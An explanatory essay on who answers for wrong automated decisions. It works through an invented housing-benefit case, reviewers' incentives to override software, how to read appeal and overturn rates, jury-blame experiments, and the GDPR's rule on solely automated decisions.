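# Who answers when an automated decision is wrong: reviewers, ombudsmen, insurers and guarantors

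## What it means for someone to answer for an automated decision

Public agencies, insurers and online platforms use software to refuse benefits, reject claims and close accounts, sometimes without an employee's approval. When a decision is wrong, the people and institutions around the software have to put it right, because nobody can cross-examine software or make it pay. Here, an *intermediary* is a person or body standing between an automated decision and the person affected, who can undo the decision or bears its cost. (EU law uses the word differently, for online platforms.) People tend to call all intermediaries "accountable", although they differ a good deal in what they can do.

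### One stopped payment

In an invented case, Maria receives 600 euros a month in housing benefit. The agency that pays her is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an automated system to make or prepare decisions. The *vendor*, the company that supplied the agency's software, also runs it. The software compares claims with payroll records. It matches Maria to the wages of another woman with the same name and flags her claim to be stopped.

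The next morning a caseworker has 200 marked claims to clear. He sees a match score and a button but no payroll record, and he approves. A *reviewer* like him checks outputs before they take effect and can *override* them, which means departing from the output at that stage. Here he is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving without an examination that could have led to a different result.

When the payment stops, Maria phones the helpline, where a clerk reads out a reason code but can do nothing about the decision. She appeals. An *appeal body*, which may be inside or outside the organisation that made the decision, re-examines it after it has taken effect. Undoing a decision after it has taken effect is a *reversal*. The official who handles Maria's appeal has her payslips but misreads them and confirms the stop. She can then go to a *tribunal*, an independent body that settles disputes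 by applying the law and can order the agency to pay. An *ombudsman* investigates complaints about how an organisation has treated people. In Maria's case, the ombudsman can criticise the months of delay and recommend compensation, but cannot rule on whether she was entitled to the benefit.

Others only pay. An *insurer* collects premiums and covers agreed losses. Here it covers the agency's legal costs but not Maria's rent. The vendor gave the agency a capped *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liability. A *guarantor* promises in advance to pay or put things right if a decision proves wrong. The vendor would be one if it had also promised every claimant a month's money for each false match.

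### Four things under one word

"Accountable" could describe almost everyone Maria dealt with, because the word runs together the power to change a decision, the duty to explain it, the liability to pay for it and exposure to blame when it goes wrong. In her case they fall like this:

| | Can change the decision | Must explain it | Pays if it was wrong | Exposed to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Yes, before it takes effect | Only to a manager | No | Heavily |
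| Helpline clerk | No | Yes, from a code | No | On the phone, daily |
| Appeal official | Yes | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| Tribunal | Yes, by order | Yes, for its own ruling | No | Hardly |
| Ombudsman | No | Yes, for its own findings | No | Hardly |
| Insurer | No | No | Yes, within the policy | No |
| Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on who else is near |

The standard academic definition of accountability covers only part of the table. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Because those consequences fall on the actor, the caseworker could explain himself to a committee and receive a reprimand without any change to Maria's payment. A typology by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, which *Crisis Governance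 at the Joints* (2026) summarises, lists gaps where nobody is to blame, nobody is able to explain, or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm, but it does not separately address who pays.

The economist Dan Davies proposes in *The Unaccountability Machine* that people can be accountable for a decision precisely to the extent that they can change it. *Accountability sinks*, Working Library's reading note on the book, quotes this as his "fundamental law of accountability". The law is hard to fault as a rule of fairness, but it doesn't describe what happens on a helpline, where clerks take callers' anger over decisions they can't change.

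Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, ask what a person needs for each job. Someone correcting errors needs the power to change the result, while someone justifying results needs insight into how the machine reached them but not the power to change them. If the person is there to absorb liability, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". They think it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible who had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Of these, Maria's caseworker had the formal power.

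His signature probably does not shift the agency's legal responsibility either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent, a program that proposes actions on customers' accounts. Its human reviewer went through three hundred proposals a day and approved a set of account freezes. The book says the deployer still answers for the frozen accounts, but offers this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its proposals.

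### Overturned, or only excused

Suppose the agency tires of Maria's letters and sends her 1,800 euros as a goodwill payment, admitting nothing. She can pay her rent, but the decision stands, her file still shows wages she never earned, and the next payroll comparison may well flag her again. To *overturn* a decision is to replace it with a different one, while to *excuse* it is to let it stand, or to pay for it, without finding anyone at fault. The tribunal can overturn the decision without blaming anyone, because it only has to settle what the agency owed Maria and can leave open who caused the error.

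Maria could get money from either a ruling in her favor or a quiet payment, but only the ruling could help other claimants. A ruling that a shared name is no evidence of income could help everyone with a common name, if the agency acts on it. A quiet payment also keeps the case out of the appeal statistics, so an agency that pays early for its worst mistakes will appear to make fewer of them. Still, for someone facing eviction next week, a fast payment with no admission may be worth more than a good ruling in nine months.

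### Where the blame goes

Davies calls the trouble at the helpline an *accountability sink*. In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". His book adds that a sink works only if it prevents the reaction of the person affected from changing how the system operates. A sink does not require a computer. *Accountability sinks*, a 250bpm blog essay on the book, reproduces one of Davies's cases, in which 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol Airport from Beijing in April 1999 without import papers. A Dutch government department ordered their destruction, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. KLM, the airline, later called the order unethical and its employees' compliance an "assessment mistake". The only safeguard had been a vague expectation that people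 who normally follow instructions would refuse this one.

In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. They inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that the plant needed. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made errors, but the headline left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored a filter that had been clogging for weeks.

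One party can pay for an automated system's error while another is blamed for it, as happened after the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged with negligent homicide.

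Crootof and colleagues use the term *liability sponge* for a human who bears legal and moral liability without any real ability to affect the outcome. They trace it to Elish and Hwang's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of blame in automated aviation. "Crumple zone" is a closely related term, but it implies that the human's blame protects someone else. As Crootof and colleagues read it, even a reviewer with real authority can be a crumple zone if the blame he takes shields the remote people who designed or bought the system.

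It is unclear how far this carries over to a benefits office. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly American, and not about legal liability. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, but a stopped benefit seldom makes headlines. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. The story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Htin argues that social workers who use predictive software are blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they comply. This is plausible, but he offers little measurement to support it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) provides some experimental support. In it, people assigned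 more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human doing the same task. Earlier studies that it cites found that people blamed an AI more than a human for the same error, so the effect probably depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

*Quasi-automation* is a description of the caseworker's morning. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses it for a system that is automated in all but name, with a human added as a rubber stamp. One of his cases is the border officer who receives a computer-generated list of passengers to search. The officer may in theory ignore it. In practice, Wagner argues, officers follow every lead, partly because each search also tests whether the software works, and they are personally liable for mistakes while its developers are not. He offers seven signs to look for:

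- little time for each decision
- low qualifications for the task
- heavy personal liability if it fails
- little support for the person doing it
- a person who must adapt to the system, when it should be the reverse
- missing information
- no real authority to disagree, or authority that the person hardly ever uses

The last sign needs care, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also seldom disagree.

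Maria's case has all of these problems, but they need different remedies. Fixing a sink requires a channel through which complaints reach someone who can change the procedure. Fixing quasi-automation requires giving the reviewer more time, information and authority. Fixing one problem can also create another. If the agency printed the caseworker's name on every letter, each decision would have an identifiable owner, but with 200 claims still waiting each morning, that owner would be a crumple zone. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) says that people who carry responsibility must have both room for discretion and something to fear from punishment, and staff in a crumple zone lack the discretion.

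### When absorbing blame helps

Davies set out to write a book against accountability sinks but changed his mind after about a year. He told Salon that a modern economy cannot run on individuals who take every decision and answer for it personally. Nor would anyone want it to. A judge who applies a written rule instead of a private opinion hands the decision to a procedure, and litigants are better off for it.

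A second benefit is candour. On 1 February 1991 a controller at Los Angeles airport, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a commuter plane was waiting, and 35 people died. Wascher worked out what had happened, went back to the tower to tell her supervisor, and later testified in full. Nobody punished her. 250bpm argues that if such honest testimony leads to a second ground radar or fewer side duties for controllers, it improves safety far more than dismissing the controller could. Wagner cites a similar idea in European aviation law, a 2014 regulation calling for a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence or wilful violations.

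The essay also describes how Boris Johnson, as prime minister, cut through procurement rules for protective equipment in March 2020 by accepting full legal responsibility himself, so that officials could act. Readers objected in the comments that this is the reverse of a sink, since a named person with real power stepped forward. They have a point, and it helps explain when the arrangement works. Whoever takes responsibility must be able to bear the consequences, and someone must still find out what went wrong and change the procedure. A reader's review, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), gives the example of the cord that any Toyota worker could pull to stop the assembly line. Maria's agency could do something similar by promising to bear the loss whenever a caseworker keeps a doubtful claim in payment, and by sending each such claim to whoever sets the matching rules.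 Caseworkers' other incentives would also affect whether they used their discretion.

### Reading the rates

The overturn rate on appeal is very easy to mistake for the error rate. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 claimants appeal, and the appeal body overturns 60 of the refusals. The *appeal rate*, the share of adverse decisions that anyone challenges, is 10%. The *overturn rate*, the share of challenged decisions that the appeal body changes, is 60%. Neither is the *error rate*, which is the share of all 1,000 refusals that were wrong.

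Assume for the moment that every appeal ruling is right. Then 60 refusals were wrong, 40 were right, and nobody has examined the other 900. If all 900 were right, the error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If all 900 were wrong, it is 960 in 1,000, or 96%. With N refusals, A appeals and V overturned, the general form is:

V/N ≤ error rate ≤ (V + N − A)/N

The width of the range is (N − A)/N, or one minus the appeal rate. A higher or lower overturn rate moves the range up or down without changing its width. If 500 people had appealed and the appeal body had again overturned 60%, the range would run from 30% to 80%.

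The 60% covers only people who appealed, and there is little reason to think they are a random sample of everyone refused. Claimants with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make 60% too high for the whole group. But claimants who are ill or have no adviser may have equally strong cases and not appeal, which would bias the figure in the other direction. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post about a health insurer's claims software, makes the mistake of giving the system an error rate above 90% because reviewers overturned nine in ten *appealed* denials. If 10 of 1,000 patients refused had appealed and nine had won, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%.

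A successful appeal does not necessarily show that the software misjudged the information it had. An appeal body may overturn a refusal because the claimant has since found a document that the agency never had. It may also make a *default decision*, ruling for the complainant because the other side did not supply the material needed for review.

The 900 go unexamined largely because of cost. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* observes that one more automated output costs very little, while each disputed decision may need individual examination. But the agency doesn't have to examine all 900. If it drew 100 of them at random and found 10 wrong, the best estimate would be 90 wrong among the 900 and 150 among the full 1,000, an error rate of 15%. Allowing for sampling error, the range would be about 11% to 22%.

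## How blame and effort decide whether a reviewer overrides

Maria's caseworker could have overridden the false match before she lost any money. A caseworker's decision to override depends on how doubtful the match looks and on how much blame and effort each choice would bring him. A short calculation separates these two factors.

### The override threshold

Say the reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability q. Accepting a wrong output costs him A in blame, and overriding a right one costs him B. Every override, justified or not, also costs him c in effort, such as a form or a phone call to a supervisor. By accepting he expects to lose qA. By overriding he expects to lose (1 − q)B + c. Overriding pays only if qA > (1 − q)B + c, which rearranges to

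q > (B + c)/(A + B)

The right-hand side is the *override threshold*, the probability of error above which overriding is better for him. Suppose his agency largely ignores a wrongly stopped payment but opens an audit when a caseworker lets a fraudulent claim continue, so that A = 1, B = 4 and c = 0.5. His threshold is then 4.5/5, or 0.9, so he will approve a stop even if he thinks it is 85% likely to be wrong.

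| Situation | A | B | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken overrides draw most of the blame | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both mistakes draw equal blame | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No blame for overrides | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No blame for overrides, little for accepted errors | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | Overriding never pays |
| No blame for anything | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Overriding never pays |

An agency that forgives every mistake gets a reviewer who approves everything, because overriding takes work and approving takes none. The same happens whenever the blame for approving a wrong output (A) is smaller than the effort of overriding it (c). Even a reviewer who is certain that the output is wrong is then better off approving it, and a promise not to punish overrides doesn't change that.

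*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a fuller mathematical model of the same problem, but without the effort term. The decision-maker in the model weighs mistakes as the organisation does, but suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made by going against the machine's recommendation. For example, a judge might fear the reaction if she releases a defendant whom the software rated dangerous and he commits a crime. In the benefits example, B = 4 could consist of 1 for the agency's loss and 3 for the extra penalty. Without the penalty or effort, the threshold would be 0.5. The penalty raises it to 0.8, and effort raises it further to 0.9.

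In their model, a larger penalty for departing from the machine's recommendation makes people follow it more and makes decisions worse for the organisation, because people stop acting on information the machine lacks. In some settings, the organisation would do better to give no recommendation. If people are afraid to override a recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest issuing it less often and withholding it when the software's prediction is uncertain. Maria's agency could send name matches to caseworkers without a proposed decision. The result assumes that people weigh evidence correctly. If they overrate their own hunches, some penalty might improve their decisions.

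### Whether to look at all

Before the caseworker opens a payroll record, he has little to go on except the system's error rate, p. At 5% that is far below his threshold, so he accepts. Suppose that looking would reveal the truth. For each wrong output he would then pay c to override and avoid A in blame, and for each right one he would accept as before. Looking is therefore worth

p(A − c)

With A = 1 and c = 0.5, that comes to 0.025 per claim at a 5% error rate and 0.005 at 1%. Suppose one unit of blame feels as bad as an hour of extra work. An override is then as bad for him as half an hour of it, and a look is worth 90 seconds at 5% errors and 18 seconds at 1%. If reading the record takes five minutes, he won't do it at either error rate. For reading to be worthwhile, the blame for an accepted mistake would have to rise from the equivalent of 60 minutes of work to 130 minutes at 5% errors,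 and to 530 at 1%.

A better system therefore gives the reviewer less reason to check it. Some of that decline is sensible, since there are fewer mistakes to find. But the few people it wrongly refuses are harmed just as much, and the reviewer's A may be only a small part of what they lose. An agency can also raise the error rate the reviewer expects, for instance by planting known errors among the claims he reviews.

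B, the blame for a mistaken override, does not appear in the inspection rule because a reviewer who knows the truth never overrides by mistake. Protecting overrides would therefore give him no new reason to open the file, unless reading it would leave him in doubt. Suppose the outputs for five of 100 claims are wrong, and reading the records makes five outputs look suspicious, four of which are wrong. He then thinks each suspicious output is 80% likely to be wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, he approves them all anyway, so the reading was wasted. If overrides are protected (B = 0), he overrides all five, which takes 2.5 in effort and avoids 4 in blame, so reading the records is worth 0.015 per claim.

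### What the calculation leaves out

Many reviewers care what happens to the person whose file they are reading. If concern about Maria losing her flat raises A from 1 to 4, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.56, and checking the file at a 5% error rate is worth seven times as much. A conscientious reviewer may therefore override even when his agency has removed all blame, although the last row of the table rules out an override in that case.

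Professional pride can also make people rely less on the machine. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people concerned about their image disregarded AI recommendations even though other people's opinions of them didn't affect their pay. In another experiment it cites, people used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how far they relied on it. The formula leaves this out, since it includes no penalty for agreeing with a machine that is right. If being seen to agree carried a penalty of 1 every time, the reviewer's threshold would drop from 0.9 to 0.7.

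The reviewer also acts on the blame he expects, which may differ from what he would get. Expected blame depends on how likely anyone is to discover the mistake. If only one wrongly refused claimant in ten appeals, and mistakes come to light in no other way, a reprimand worth 10 gives an A of 1. The formula also doesn't explain how he arrives at q. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it, would lower his suspicion, and changing the penalties might not correct that.

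### Whom jurors blame

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, measured how people divide fault between a human and a machine. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read 16 reports of crashes in which a semi-autonomous car had handed control to its driver. They marked fault on a scale from 0, definitely the driver, to 100, definitely the AI. The average was 12.5, although in some reports the handover came just before the crash or in torrential rain. When the alternative to the driver was the AI's developers or the company behind it, separate groups of 30 gave averages of 12.5 and 15.4. Avery calls this tendency to blame the human "fumble bias".

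Avery's bail experiment is closer to the caseworker's position, because a driver who suddenly gets the wheel is not reviewing a decision. Its 130 participants read about a judge who followed an adviser's recommendation and set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant, a 26-year-old Black man, could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the case against him collapsed. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the adviser was an AI, and half that it was a human expert. They rated who was at fault, with 0 again meaning entirely the judge. The average was 37.6 for the AI adviser and 46.8 for the human one, and the rating for the human adviser was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

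This is evidence about A in the formula, because the judge followed a bad recommendation. It counts against the idea that people can shift the blame to a machine by following it. The experiment did not measure B, because the judge followed the recommendation in every version. The scale also measures only shares of fault, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have received more or less total blame after deciding alone.

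Blame also depended on what participants knew. In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery told half about research showing that people are at a disadvantage when they take over from machines. Their average blame rating was 49.4, close to an even split, compared with 38.3 for the others. The explanation was deliberately one-sided, and jurors in a real trial would probably hear a competing account.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) found that, in scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, input from an AI lowered the responsibility participants assigned to a biased human decision-maker about as much as input from a human adviser did. In Avery's bail case, by contrast, the AI absorbed less blame than the human adviser. The experiment on AI and human teammates described earlier is closer to Avery's result. It is therefore unsettled how much following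 a machine protects a reviewer from blame, and the answer may depend on whether people are rating the human alone or dividing fault between two parties.

Research on medical liability has also tested what happens when the human departs from the machine. A 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed:

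| What participants read about AI | Sided with the patient's side |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The 50% and 75% figures can't be used as A and B to get a threshold of 0.6 before any effort, because they belong to different outputs. The 50% measures the blame for accepting a wrong all-clear, while the 75% measures the blame for rejecting a correct warning. Working out a threshold for either output also requires knowing how jurors would treat a false alarm, and the study covered only missed abnormalities.

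Suppose jurors would side with the patient 10% of the time after a false alarm. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits, not effort, would dismiss a warning if she were more than 88% sure it was wrong (75/85). She would overrule an all-clear once her suspicion passed 17% (10/60). Fear of liability would therefore make her more willing to overrule the machine's all-clears than its warnings. This would probably mean more follow-up scans for healthy people, though the exact thresholds depend on the invented 10%.

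Telling jurors the AI's error rate may well be fairer to the radiologist, but in this study it cut the liability for accepting a wrong all-clear by about a third. Under the inspection rule, her motive to check an all-clear would fall by at least as much. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, also says that people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know it makes errors, so disclosing the error rate probably lowers B as well.

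Other experiments also find that doctors can face more blame when they depart from a machine's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. They describe an earlier worry among legal scholars that doctors would face more liability for following unusual AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe the American evidence as pointing the other way, with lay jurors more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject AI advice. In some countries, court-appointed experts settle liability, and they may not share jurors' instincts.

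The formula treats effort and blame separately, but a reviewer can sometimes reduce blame by making more effort. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about another missed bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault when she had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. The second reading didn't help the patient, because the bleed was missed either way, but it gave the radiologist some protection from blame. That protection is a reason to look that p(A − c) omits.

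### How judges and umpires responded

Studies of mock jurors can show what blame might follow a decision, but not whether decision-makers change their behaviour to avoid it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines that question using a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. Judges could already get a low, moderate or high risk rating for each defendant. The law added a recommendation that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason by phone, which could be as short as "flight risk".

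In about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, so part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for this, concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, where judges would have learned almost nothing new from a low rating.

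Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge could point to the law if a released defendant committed a crime. In the formula, the output is "release without money" and this protection lowers A. Suppose A falls from 4 to 2, B stays at 1 and effort is negligible. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the judge stops demanding money from defendants whose risk of misconduct lies between those two figures.

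After the change, about 54% of low- and moderate-risk defendants still did not get lenient bail. That figure would be far lower if judges had simply deferred to recommendations. The formula can explain this if B was small. Nobody can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well outside, so a judge who wrongly overrides in the harsh direction is seldom caught. But Albright did not observe blame directly, and some judges may have followed the recommendation because they took it as the legislature's policy, regardless of the effect on their reputations. In an abstract for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright claims more broadly that the results fit recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

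Elections test the opposite case, in which the machine recommends detention and a judge who releases someone takes the risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The formula predicts this pattern if an approaching election temporarily raises B. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little, so the extra deference had no clear benefit for public safety.

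In professional tennis, officials make the call first and a machine may then correct it. Almog and colleagues studied what happened after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually settles the point, but reversing a wrong "out" call can start another argument, because play has stopped and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it. After the change, officials shifted towards the mistake that was easier to correct. For balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1.

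Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care once a machine could catch their errors. Within 100 millimetres of the line, officials' initial error rate was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hawk-Eye corrected mistakes in front of a stadium, so it may have raised A while reducing the harm. A benefits agency that quietly fixes errors on appeal would not create that pressure. The comparison covers 109 matches before review and 589 after it. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, although the shift between the two kinds of error also appeared when the researchers compared the same tournaments.

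The effect of a public correction can be short-lived. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls, with a camera system making the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that after the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near the disputed edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game.

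### The argument for shielding overrides

When the threshold is 0.9, a reviewer accepts outputs he thinks are probably wrong. Protecting him from blame for overrides lowers the threshold to 0.5 without hiring anyone or changing the software. The earlier proposal that Maria's agency bear the loss from mistaken overrides would do this, provided the agency still held him responsible for errors he accepts without good reason. Protecting him from blame for those errors too would remove his reason to override.

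Complete protection can lead reviewers to override everything when overriding is easy. If an override takes one click (c = 0.05) and B is zero, the threshold is 0.05. With a system that is wrong 6% of the time, the reviewer then minimizes combined effort and blame by overriding every output without reading it. Leaving B at 1, equal to A, would put the threshold at 0.525. In the terms of McLaughlin and Spiess, the agency should remove the extra penalty for contradicting the machine and keep the ordinary penalty for being wrong.

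An agency could instead protect only overrides that the reviewer explains. This discourages blind overriding and leaves a record that others can check, but it adds effort. If writing the reason raises c from 0.5 to 0.8, the shielded threshold is 0.8, which removes most of the gain. Kentucky judges can give their reason aloud in a few words, which takes almost no effort, but a reason like "flight risk" gives a later reader very little information.

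Shielding also helps only if the reviewer's suspicions are reliable. When he is 70% sure that outputs are wrong, about 70% of them should be wrong. If only 20% are, lowering his threshold for overriding will replace correct decisions with mistaken ones. The agency can check this by re-examining a random sample of overrides, together with some outputs that he doubted but accepted. If it used the results to punish honest mistakes, B would rise again.

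An agency can promise not to discipline a caseworker, but it cannot promise that a jury, a newspaper or an electorate won't blame them. A legislature can do more, by limiting personal liability or by writing the protected choice into law. Kentucky's law gave judges a justification to cite when they released people, and they released people more often. It gave no such justification to a judge who wanted to release someone with a high risk rating.

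## Human sign-off before a decision takes effect

Protecting a reviewer from blame does little good if he can't tell which outputs are wrong. Whether he can depends on how the agency arranges the sign-off: what he sees on screen, in what order, how long he has, what he can do if he doubts an output, and what goes into the file afterwards. A bad choice on any of these can turn even a conscientious reviewer's check into a formality.

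### From the screen to the file

Maria's caseworker needed a date of birth or an address from the payroll record to catch the false match. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, an opinion piece about hiring software, Montgomery (2026) argues that reviewers see a recommendation without the reasoning behind it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, recommends giving reviewers a rationale and a confidence score.

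However, the evidence that explanations help reviewers is poor. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones. In one of these experiments, the explanations had no connection to how the algorithm worked. The caseworker would probably learn more from the payroll record itself than from a note that the names match with high confidence.

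It also matters when Maria's caseworker sees the score. If he sees it first, he starts from "stop the payment" and has to find a reason to disagree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The caseworker could compare Maria's claim with the payroll record and decide whether they describe the same woman before opening the score. But this takes time, and an agency that requires it for every claim gives up much of the labour the software was supposed to save.

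A caseworker who must review 200 claims in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each, without a break. At five minutes a record, reading them all would take almost 17 hours. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which the reviewer follows the output without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which he follows it despite having seen that evidence. They associate the weak kind with negligence and the strong kind with undue deference to the machine, but they don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. At 200 claims a day, whoever set the workload is mostly responsible for the caseworker's errors, and training him about bias would not give him time to read the records.

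Suppose he does find a mismatch. What he can do about it depends on the choices the system gives him. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a model from the theory of computation, in which a machine can pause to consult an outside source. Here the outside source is the human. They describe three arrangements:

- *Trivial monitoring*: the human can let the process run or halt it, but cannot otherwise affect the result.
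- *Endpoint action*: the machine does its work and then hands over once, and the human's answer is the result.
- *Involved interaction*: the machine consults the human repeatedly, and the answers change what it does next.

In Maria's case, the caseworker might only be able to block the stop, or he might be able to choose between stopping the payment, continuing it and asking for payslips. With involved interaction, he could enter the two dates of birth and have the software run the match again. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more influence over the process and more insight into it. They concede that it can tire people out and makes it harder to establish whose input caused a mistake. It can also be a sham if the human has to answer twenty questions and none of the answers can change the outcome.

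The EDPS notes that reviewers with the formal power to override a system may still hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Those consequences are the extra penalty that raised the override threshold. An organisation can also recruit experts without giving them any power. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

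Once the caseworker clicks, the file contains his name, a time and the word "approved". As Montgomery points out, such a record presents the approval as a human decision and leaves out whether the caseworker had any other practical choice. Presenting a decision as human can be useful to the organisations involved. Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, argues that employers make the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them, is suing the company, and in June 2026 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. If Maria's agency also stored what was on the caseworker's screen and whether he opened the payroll record, the official handling her appeal could tell whether he had spent ten seconds or ten minutes on the approval.

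### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as stopping their housing benefit. An organisation can leave such decisions to software alone only under certain exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract or a specific law permits it. It must then provide safeguards, which commonly include a way to have a human reconsider the decision.

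If a human approves a decision before it takes effect, the decision is no longer *solely* automated, at least on a literal reading. Clicking through 200 claims at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes of staff time, compared with almost 17 hours for reading the records. If both take the agency outside Article 22, the agency has a reason to add a reviewer and a strong financial reason to have that person only click through. Maria is then worse off in law than if no human had been involved, because she loses the safeguards for fully automated decisions and gets no real review in exchange.

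Green quotes 2018 guidance from a group of EU data protection authorities, which requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and similar British guidance from 2020. The EDPS briefing goes further and recommends that deployers presume decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The presumption is only advice, because the briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation.

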